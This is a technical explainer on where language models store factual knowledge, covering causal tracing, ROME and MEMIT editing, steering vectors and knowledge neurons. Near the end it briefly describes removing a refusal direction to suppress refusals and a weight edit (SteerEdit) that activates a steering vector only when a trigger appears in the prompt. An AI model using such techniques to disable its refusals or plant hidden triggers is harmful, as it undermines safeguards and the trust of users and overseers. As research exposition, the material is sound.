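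The matrix $C$ reduces this leakage when keys overlap along directions that most keys share. Suppose $k_*=(1,1)$ and another key is $(1,0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the second key receives half of the change. If keys are typically three times as large in the first coordinate as in the second, $C$ might instead be a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, and the share falls to 10%. The share is smaller because most keys have a large first coordinate, so having one in common is poor evidence that two keys belong to the same subject.

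The formula for the edit divides by $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$, so the edit becomes enormous when this number is close to zero. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, reproduced a known failure of this kind by editing GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. The subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator and the size of the edit were both outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand, and the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

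Apart from such failures, ROME is quite precise. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact. The edit made the new fact more probable than the old one in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. The model still favoured the original answer in 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but the physicist Robert Millikan's field did not change.

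This selectivity comes from the key, which sets how much of $\Lambda$ the edit adds, just as the input sets how much of a vector is added by Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapters. The effect of ROME's edit therefore depends on the subject, whereas a fixed steering vector is added regardless of the subject.

Each edit changes a fact in one direction only, so changing both directions takes two edits. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because the second prompt never produces the Space Needle's key before the answer.

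ROME shows that one matrix can hold a new fact, but not that the old one was stored there. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, based on averaged tracing results, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. The new fact is also spread across the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the edit makes small changes to nearly all of the matrix's roughly 10 million numbers, and these changes encode the fact only through their combined effect on one key.

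### Ten thousand facts in six layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits larger batches and spreads each change over several layers. Tracing in GPT-J suggested that the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 jointly help the model recall facts, so MEMIT edits all six.

For each fact, it first finds the activation $z$ that the subject's last token would need at layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. The gap to close is $z-h$, where $h$ is the current activation at that layer. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At layer $l$, it edits the MLP to add

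$$\frac{z-h}{8-l+1}$$

Layer 3 should therefore close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If every layer closes its full share, all six contribute equally. But an edit to one layer changes the activations and keys in all the layers above it, so MEMIT runs the model again and measures the remaining gap before editing each layer.

Within a layer, MEMIT can't force thousands of new values to be exact without damaging the old links. It finds the change $\Delta$ that best balances the two:

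$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the desired changes in their values. $C_0$ has the same role as ROME's $C$, but is multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the method protects the old links. Stronger protection can make a layer fall further short of its share, which is another reason to measure the gap again at the next layer.

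Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The model then correctly answered 96.7% of questions about those facts and 89.7% of reworded versions, up from about 26% before editing. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy was 21.0% on questions about the edited facts and fell to 0.9% on unrelated facts.

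Leakage may explain much of this collapse. Suppose that each edit shifts an unrelated subject 2% as much as it shifts its own subject, in a random direction. These shifts partly cancel, but their sum still grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 10,000 edits shift the unrelated subject $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$ times as much as one edit shifts its own subject. A few edits of the kind that broke the model on China could also have caused the collapse.

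MEMIT is still widely used, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact before editing it. It is hard to call a fact that MEMIT writes local to any one layer, because the new answer depends on six small contributions, none of which would normally be enough alone.

### From the subject to the answer

At the early site, the model hasn't yet processed the words that specify which fact the prompt asks for. In "Beats Music is owned by", the token "Music" can't carry the information that the prompt asks about ownership, because "is owned by" comes later. This leaves open how the model gets from "Music" to "Apple".

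In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked the flow of information between tokens in GPT-2 XL. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

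Across the layers, the activation at the subject's last token comes to encode words related to the subject. Geva and colleagues passed this activation through the unembedding matrix at each layer and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. At layer 40, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive MLPs early in the network cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%. Early MLPs, below the layers where Meng and colleagues' traces peaked, therefore also add much of this information.

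In the last step, the network picks out the one attribute needed to answer the prompt, mostly through attention. In 68.2% of the prompts, the attention output at the last token had the model's answer as its top word in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output.

Geva and colleagues' results suggest that this last step does more than copy the answer, which is how Meng and colleagues had described it. Just before extraction, the answer at the subject position ranked only about 1,000th on average among the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they also found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and some heads held hundreds.

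A single fact may therefore depend on two sets of weights, the early MLPs that enrich the subject and the later heads that extract the answer. The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence from the blocking experiments, because it relies on decoding activations with the unembedding matrix. The activation at the subject could already contain "Apple" in a form this matrix can't decode, and the head might only convert it to a form the matrix can decode.

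### How precisely can tracing locate a fact?

For most facts, tracing points fairly consistently to the last token of the subject's name and to a rough depth in the network, but the exact layer varies. Benz and colleagues traced several wordings of the same facts in GPT-2 XL and recorded the layer that tracing picked out.

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
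| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

For Elon Musk's birthplace, the trace pointed to layer 7. Benz and colleagues say that these few examples can't settle the matter, and that the rewordings tended to point to a similar region of the model.

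The first and third prompts in the table both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so its clean activations at "Tower" are the same for both prompts at every layer. If both traces peak at that token, the difference between their peak layers, 16 and 20, must come from how the rest of the prompt uses the result or from the random noise in the corrupted run, not from where the model looked up the fact. A small difference of either kind can move a peak by several layers if the effect is nearly constant around it. The exact layer is therefore a poor guide to where the model stores a fact, even when the trace is sound.

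A stricter test is to find which layers the model can do without. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* does this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers first find the earliest layer at which they can freeze the activations at the name and still get "German". They then try skipping layers before that point by passing one layer's output at the name directly to a later layer and filling the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers' processing of Merkel's name.

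For most facts, the necessary layers ended in the early to middle part of the network, as in the earlier studies. But there was usually more than one necessary layer, and they were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer. This contradicts the simplest view, that each fact is stored in one layer, but partly fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. The alternative sets were deeper and longer than the ones the models normally use, and the search gives layers inputs they never normally receive. The results therefore show that other layers can produce the answer, but not necessarily that they do so in an ordinary run.

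### Tracing in other kinds of model

Researchers have begun to extend causal tracing beyond fixed facts and ordinary text models. *PRISM Edit* (2026) applies it to facts that change over time. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to networks that send each token through only some of their MLPs, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies it to a model that handles both speech and text.

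Masked diffusion models are a harder test of whether the early site is general, because they don't write from left to right. They start with an answer that is all blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to every other, including later ones. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary models of similar size. All four had the same two sites, an early one in the MLPs at the subject's last token and a late one in the attention at the answer. It is unsurprising that Dream has the same sites, since it started from the weights of an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5. The LLaDA result is much stronger evidence because LLaDA was trained from scratch.

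The tracing peaks were lower and broader in the diffusion models. Tracing tends to give sharper peaks for facts to which a model assigns high probability, so Park and Jo compared each pair of models on facts to which both gave similar probabilities. The diffusion models' peaks were still lower, so they conclude that recall in these models is more distributed.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) examined the early site in LLaDA more closely in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They corrupted prompts by blanking out the subject instead of adding noise, then measured how much of the lost probability each restoration recovered. No single MLP recovered more than about 3%, but restoring the first layer's attention together with the next eight MLPs recovered 94%. Most of the first layer's contribution came from the subject's tokens attending to the words for the relation. The key in LLaDA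 therefore depends on the wording of the relation as well as on the subject, so one fact has a range of keys.

An edit fitted to one sentence may not carry over to other wordings or reversed questions, because they produce different keys. Guo and colleagues fitted their edits to many partly blanked versions of the sentence, with the subject hidden in some and the object in others. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA, while editors designed for ordinary models gained less than three points. The layers are the same for all these questions, so knowing which layers to edit isn't enough to change the model's answers to all of them.

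Different facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Merkel's mother tongue and the owner of Beats Music, also seem to pass through early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. This site is stable, but the network uses it for factual recall in general. The key, a direction in activation space, distinguishes one fact from another within it.

### Rules peak at more than one depth

In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced rules rather than facts about named subjects. They used 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each in three forms. For the geometric mean of two numbers, the formula is $\sqrt{ab}$, the description is a phrase such as "the square root of the product", and an instance is a worked case with specific numbers.

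In all four models, the effects were strongest at the subject's last token, but the forms peaked at different depths:

| Model | Formula and description | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | layers 2–4 | layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | layers 3–5 | layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | layers 7–9 | layers 15–16 |

The gap of about seven to eleven layers is much harder to dismiss than the shifts between wordings of the Eiffel Tower fact, because it appears in averages over many prompts and has the same direction in every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't store a rule in one place, and they edit the early layers for the first two forms and the middle layers for instances. This method scored an average of 13.9 points higher than the best existing method on applying the changed rule to numbers.

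The model may store the rule only once, even though the traces peak at two depths. Completing a formula mostly takes recall, while completing an instance also takes arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements became readable only after the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so the later peak may mark where the model prepares or carries out the calculation. Tracing an instance whose answer the model has memorised, such as the square root of 16, could help to test this. If that trace peaked early, as the formula's does, the depth of the peak would depend on how much the model has to compute and not on where it keeps the rule.

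## Does changing behaviour at one place show that the knowledge is stored there?

ROME can make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris by changing one matrix, and a steering vector can change a model's answers from a single layer. It is tempting to conclude that the knowledge must be at the place where the change worked. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Changing the model at a particular place changes its answers about a subject in the intended way.
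2. A comparable change at other places would not have worked as well.
3. The change works by altering something that the model normally uses at that place to produce those answers.
4. What the model uses there is the stored knowledge itself, and not something it has computed from knowledge elsewhere.
5. Therefore, the model stores its knowledge of the subject at that place.

A "place" can be a set of weights, a layer and token position, or a direction. Most steering and editing experiments test only whether changing the model at one of these places changes its behaviour, not whether the knowledge is stored there.

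### Edits succeed in the wrong layers

If a model stores a fact in particular layers, editing those layers should work better than editing others. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this separately for each fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. They used causal tracing on GPT-J's MLPs for 652 CounterFact statements that the model completes correctly, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. For many facts, restoration had its largest effect outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

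The researchers then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact, trying nine layers one at a time. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\frac{p'(o_{\text{new}})-p(o_{\text{new}})}{1-p(o_{\text{new}})}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the new answer's probabilities before and after the edit. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

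These percentages are less striking than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation between layers must come from the last layer. ROME works at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, so a poor result there is expected. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

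But this ceiling doesn't explain everything. When the researchers fine-tuned one layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation, and tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points. Tracing also added 0.2 points to the prediction of ROME's success for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. ROME's near-uniform success also counts against the second premise, because it means researchers can write a new answer into layers where tracing shows little sign of the old one.

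Writing a new fact may be the wrong test, since it doesn't require finding the old one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks. The table illustrates them with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variation, in percentage points, from adding tracing with any of four editing methods.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
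|---|---|---|
| Original task | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise obscures the name | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise obscures the name | 3.2 |

Causal tracing hardly helped with erasing a fact, the task for which the fact's location should matter most. It helped somewhat with Fact Forcing, but only when the researchers used fine-tuning. Fact Forcing closely resembles causal tracing, since both try to recover the right answer from a name with noise added. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

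Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If layers 10 to 14 together raise the logit for "Spain" by 5, an edit that raises "Sweden" by 9 can change the answer whether it is made at layer 6 or layer 20, and the original 5 points for "Spain" remain. Erasure can work the same way, by subtracting 5 from the logit for "Spain" at another layer. If so, tracing may correctly identify where information about a fact passes in a normal run, but a successful edit can't confirm that location.

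The experiments covered short English statements and two models with at most 6 billion weights. A newer test on mistakes by AI agents, in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), had mixed results. In a Qwen model, an edit aimed at the located weights met all the researchers' criteria in all three training runs, with about a fifth as many trained parameters as ordinary fine-tuning. In other model families, the aimed edits failed or were unstable.

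### Random heads can work as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how testing the second premise by comparing the chosen place with random places can mislead.

The researchers started from a method Li and colleagues used in 2023 to make a model more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama model, to separate true answers from false ones. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a mean-difference vector at each. They scored the model's answers to TruthfulQA for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two averages so that evasive answers wouldn't score well. They repeated the experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering at the heads chosen by probe accuracy worked much better than steering at the random heads,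 which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

This is weaker evidence that truthfulness is localised in the probed heads than it looks, because the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its steering vector, which is the mean difference between them, will be mostly noise. Steering at that head may then fail because the vector is bad, even though a better one would have worked.

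Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. For each question $x_i$, they took a truthful answer $y_i^+$ and a false one $y_i^-$, and trained the edit to minimise

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. The two logarithms measure how far the edit has raised the truthful answer relative to the false one, and $1/(2\tau)$ is the target. At $\tau=0.5$, the target is 1, which multiplies the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by about 2.7. A fixed target keeps the training from pushing the probabilities ever further apart.

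To confine the edit to a set of heads $H$, they used a rank-1 adapter of a special form. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream $r$, the edited stream is

$$r'=r+(a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in H}W_h b_h$$

Each $b_h$ is a trained steering vector for one head, and $a\cdot o$ sets the strength for each input. Heads outside $H$ have no vector.

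With these trained edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as adapters trained at all the heads, which the researchers treat as the best achievable result. But the random sets of heads that had failed before now often did just as well. The earlier difference came from the quality of the vectors, not from which heads were edited.

Sixteen heads might still allow too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the result for all heads, and none of those five had high probing accuracy. If the same proportion holds across the model, about 200 heads would each match that result, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from roughly 70 to 430.

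The single-head edits are less narrow than they sound. Each writes through one head, but its strength can depend, through $a$, on the outputs of every head in the layer. Location also matters to some extent, since the other 19 heads fell short. Training may also have built a new route to truthful answers at heads that previously played no part in producing them. That would support Wang and Veitch's conclusion, though, because if training can build such a route at many heads, success at one of them reveals little about what that head did originally.

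The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that these heads might be special for what the model "knows", but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

### Similar gains from different layers

Trained vectors can also work almost equally well at many depths. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors one at a time, adding each at a single layer. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems.

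In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, the average score on six maths tests was 14.3% without a vector. Vectors trained at 25 of the layers raised it to between 35.1% and 40.1%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. The exceptions were two late layers, where a normalisation step seems to have weakened the vectors, and the last layer, at 29.4%. Some of the improvement doesn't require a vector, because the unsteered model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling.

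An early vector might work by turning into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network. To test this, the researchers measured the shift that each vector caused at later layers and compared it with the vectors trained there. The shift from layer 14's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. When the layers were far apart, the shift was usually nearly perpendicular to the trained vector.

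The effects nevertheless became similar by the final layer, where the average shifts caused by vectors from any two layers except the last had a cosine of at least 0.75. Different directions in the middle of the network can therefore lead to much the same final change, though some directions work better than others. When the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, neither performed as well.

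The last layer's vector worked differently. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt without any vector produced about three-quarters of the same gain. The word can raise scores without containing the model's knowledge of mathematics, so the improved scores alone don't show that the vector contains that knowledge.

### Steering with far more than natural force

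The third premise, that a change works by altering something the model normally uses, needs a different test. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the activation a model produces by itself when it performs a task. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had built from the outputs of selected attention heads.

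The model processed each prompt twice, once with ten correct worked examples and once with the answers to those examples shuffled. The difference between the two activations at the last token is the natural change that correct examples cause. If steering recreates this change, then copying the activation from the run with correct examples into the shuffled run should work, and so should a steering vector the same size as the natural change.

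The researchers chose one task for each model on which steering worked, the past tense for Qwen2.5 7B and English-to-Spanish translation for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much each change favoured the right answer over an alternative. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the gain from copying the last token's natural activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
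|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Vector for the other task, same size as the function vector | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same size as the function vector | 17.5 | −31.6 |

Neither model passed the test. The function vectors were effective at 77 times the length of the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, but they had almost no effect at natural length.

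The direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. Only the right task's vector had a large effect in Llama, whereas in Qwen the wrong task's vector worked slightly better than the right one. The function vector's success in Qwen therefore isn't even good evidence of a direction specific to the past tense. Shih and colleagues warn against treating this as a general difference between the models, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

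The natural activation could be expected to fail in this test. The researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the heads whose outputs make up the vectors are all in later layers. So in the run with correct examples, the researchers copied the activation before those heads had contributed to it, which may also explain why the natural change was so small. A comparison just above those heads would be more informative.

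The large vector might still produce a natural activation in later layers. To check, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

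*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports a similar gap for directions thought to control whether a model declines to answer because it doesn't know the subject, a case closer to factual knowledge. Published steering experiments had added vectors about twice as long as the whole activation. Swapping in the values that these directions take on natural inputs instead carried over little of the behaviour. A large enough added vector can affect later layers in ways that natural variation along the same direction never does.

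Even if a direction passes this test and the model does use it normally, the fourth premise may still be false, because an activation at layer 15 is produced by weights in earlier layers. Editing the weights directly doesn't remove the problem, because the researcher's edit can itself put the vector in those weights. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that changing the column of weights through which an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream amounts to adding a steering vector that the neuron switches on. The paper's SteerEdit method uses this to make a vector act only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

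### What a stronger experiment needs

A successful edit shows that a change at that place is sufficient to change the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. Someone who only wants to control the model needs nothing more. But this is weaker than sufficiency in Zou and colleagues' sense, which concerns the pattern the model itself produces there, because an edit may introduce a pattern that the model never produces on its own.

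Showing that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour doesn't show that it is necessary, which requires a separate test. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, one direction in Llama was nearly sufficient to make the model decline to answer, but removing it at the token for the subject hardly reduced the behaviour. In Gemma, the opposite was true. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that adding a direction at one token makes a model refuse, but removing it at that token suppresses refusal only weakly. Removing the direction at every layer and token does suppress refusal.

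Removing information at one place may leave the model's answer unchanged because the model has another copy. Even when the removal does change the answer, that place may only pass on information stored elsewhere, as the final activation at the last token does for every answer. Removal is therefore better evidence when the model's unrelated answers stay the same, and when removing something of similar size elsewhere has little effect.

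Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that passes much stricter tests. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they shifted the layer 12 activation by the average difference between activations for 0 and for 1, without changing the written text.

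The model then applied the next move to the altered bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. After random edits with the same number of dimensions, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed with it. A vector that merely favoured one answer would not have this effect, so the model must be using the altered bit in its next step.

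They then looked for the route from the bit to the next state. In the first version of the task, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, and restoring it brought the effect back. In the second version, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect, while four together accounted for about 69%, far more than random sets of four usually did. In both versions, the bit occupied only one or two directions at its token. Information can therefore be confined to a few directions even when the computation that uses it is spread over several layers.

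The bit comes from the prompt, so this experiment concerns working memory, not facts in the weights. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) comes closer to testing stored facts, using a model built with an addressable memory. When the model looked up a fact, one memory unit received 93% to 98% of the lookup weight, and interventions on other units left recall intact. The model used the same unit when it needed the fact for the second step of a longer question. This is good evidence that one unit controls each fact, although the researchers don't rule out that other weights carry related information. The result may not apply to ordinary transformers, which have no such separate memory.

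### What a better narrow vector shows

If a biology vector added at layer 15 corrects more biology answers than a general vector does, with the same side effects on other text, we can draw two conclusions about directions at that layer. On those questions, the later layers must respond differently to the biology direction than to the general one. Biology questions also probably share part of the shift they need, and averaging probably removed some of that shared part from the general vector.

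A biology vector trained at layer 8 or layer 20 might work as well as the one at layer 15, so the result doesn't show that layer 15 is special. It also doesn't show that a general vector must be worse, because the biology vector's advantage might disappear if researchers optimised both vectors. The probed heads similarly lost their advantage over random heads when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits at both sets of heads. To find out whether the model normally relies on the biology direction, researchers would have to test the direction at its natural size and check whether removing it harms biology answers more than other answers.

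Even a vector that passed all these tests could depend on weights shared between subjects. For example, one MLP matrix might store facts about both biology and law, with questions about each producing different keys. A vector that made the biology keys clearer would improve answers about biology but not law, even though the same matrix stores both sets of facts.

A single broad vector can also affect subjects that the model stores in different places. For example, the model might keep its biology facts in layer 10 and its legal facts in layer 20, while a direction in an earlier layer determines how carefully it answers any question. Steering along that direction could then improve its answers in both subjects equally.

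Researchers have to intervene on the weights to learn where the biology facts are stored. If certain weights hold those facts, disabling them should make the model fail biology questions in many wordings but leave it able to answer questions about law. Disabling a similar number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers should not have the same effect.

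## Is knowledge of a domain held together or spread out?

To disable a model's biology facts without affecting its legal facts, researchers need to know which parts of the model to disable. The smallest candidate is a neuron in an MLP, which computes one number from the activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and if a few hundred of them handled biology and nothing else, knowledge of biology would be localised in those neurons' weights.

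### A handful of neurons for each fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, argued that a few neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer Google model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. To score a neuron, they raised its value $w$ from zero to its normal value on the prompt, $\bar w$, and added up the changes in the probability $P$ of the right answer:

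$$\text{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

The second equality follows from ordinary calculus, and it means the score is how much the answer's probability would fall if the researchers switched off only that neuron.

For each fact, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron on most wordings of the fact. They kept 4.13 neurons per fact on average, but this small number partly reflects their choice of threshold, because they adjusted what counted as "most" until the average fell between two and five.

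Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%. Some drop was almost certain, because the researchers had selected neurons that lower this probability when switched off. The more striking result is that most of the probability remained.

Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. These neurons therefore seem to group facts by relation. Ireland's capital and Ireland's official language both belong to geography, but they may have no neurons in common. However, the 0.09 figure is an average over all pairs of different relations, so facts with closely related relations could share more.

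In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, and it worked about as well. They found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Switching off the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore tracks both the grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together.

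Switching off these neurons seldom changed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. The largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tested ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one weight matrix. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

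This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. "Tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache", so ROME's edit might not affect it even if the model's original knowledge of dentists covers both. A fact that depends on forty neurons would also remain after the loss of four. The experiments show that a few high-scoring neurons don't contain a whole fact, and that the method doesn't distinguish facts from habits of word choice.

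### One job per neuron, many neurons per subject

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. According to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

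Cammarata now thinks an image-model neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* explains. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. Many researchers had used it as the standard example of their view that neurons often respond to unrelated things. Cammarata also thinks that neurons in language models gain related meanings as they develop. One first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

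Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. He could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With a sample of that size, sampling error would rarely exceed 4 percentage points. The definition of "one meaning" is a larger source of uncertainty, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose.

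The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the problem. An ingenious person can find one description that fits almost any list of examples. A stricter test would be to write the description first and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to new text. Cammarata has promised a technical paper on the language models, which may show how strict his test was.

He could be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them, as Hyperdimensional's sympathetic response, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, acknowledges. The main difficulty in applying his finding to the storage of knowledge is that it concerns how many concepts each neuron responds to, not how many neurons respond to each concept. Suppose that six neurons in six different layers respond only to genetics. The model's handling of genetics still involves all six, and switching off one may change very little. Conversely,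 a neuron may respond to both genetics and tax law even if each subject depends on that neuron alone.

Cammarata's examples suggest that a subject like biology would need a great many neurons. One neuron he describes tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He also reports that larger models have narrower neurons. If so, a broad subject would involve more neurons as models grow, even though each neuron became easier to understand.

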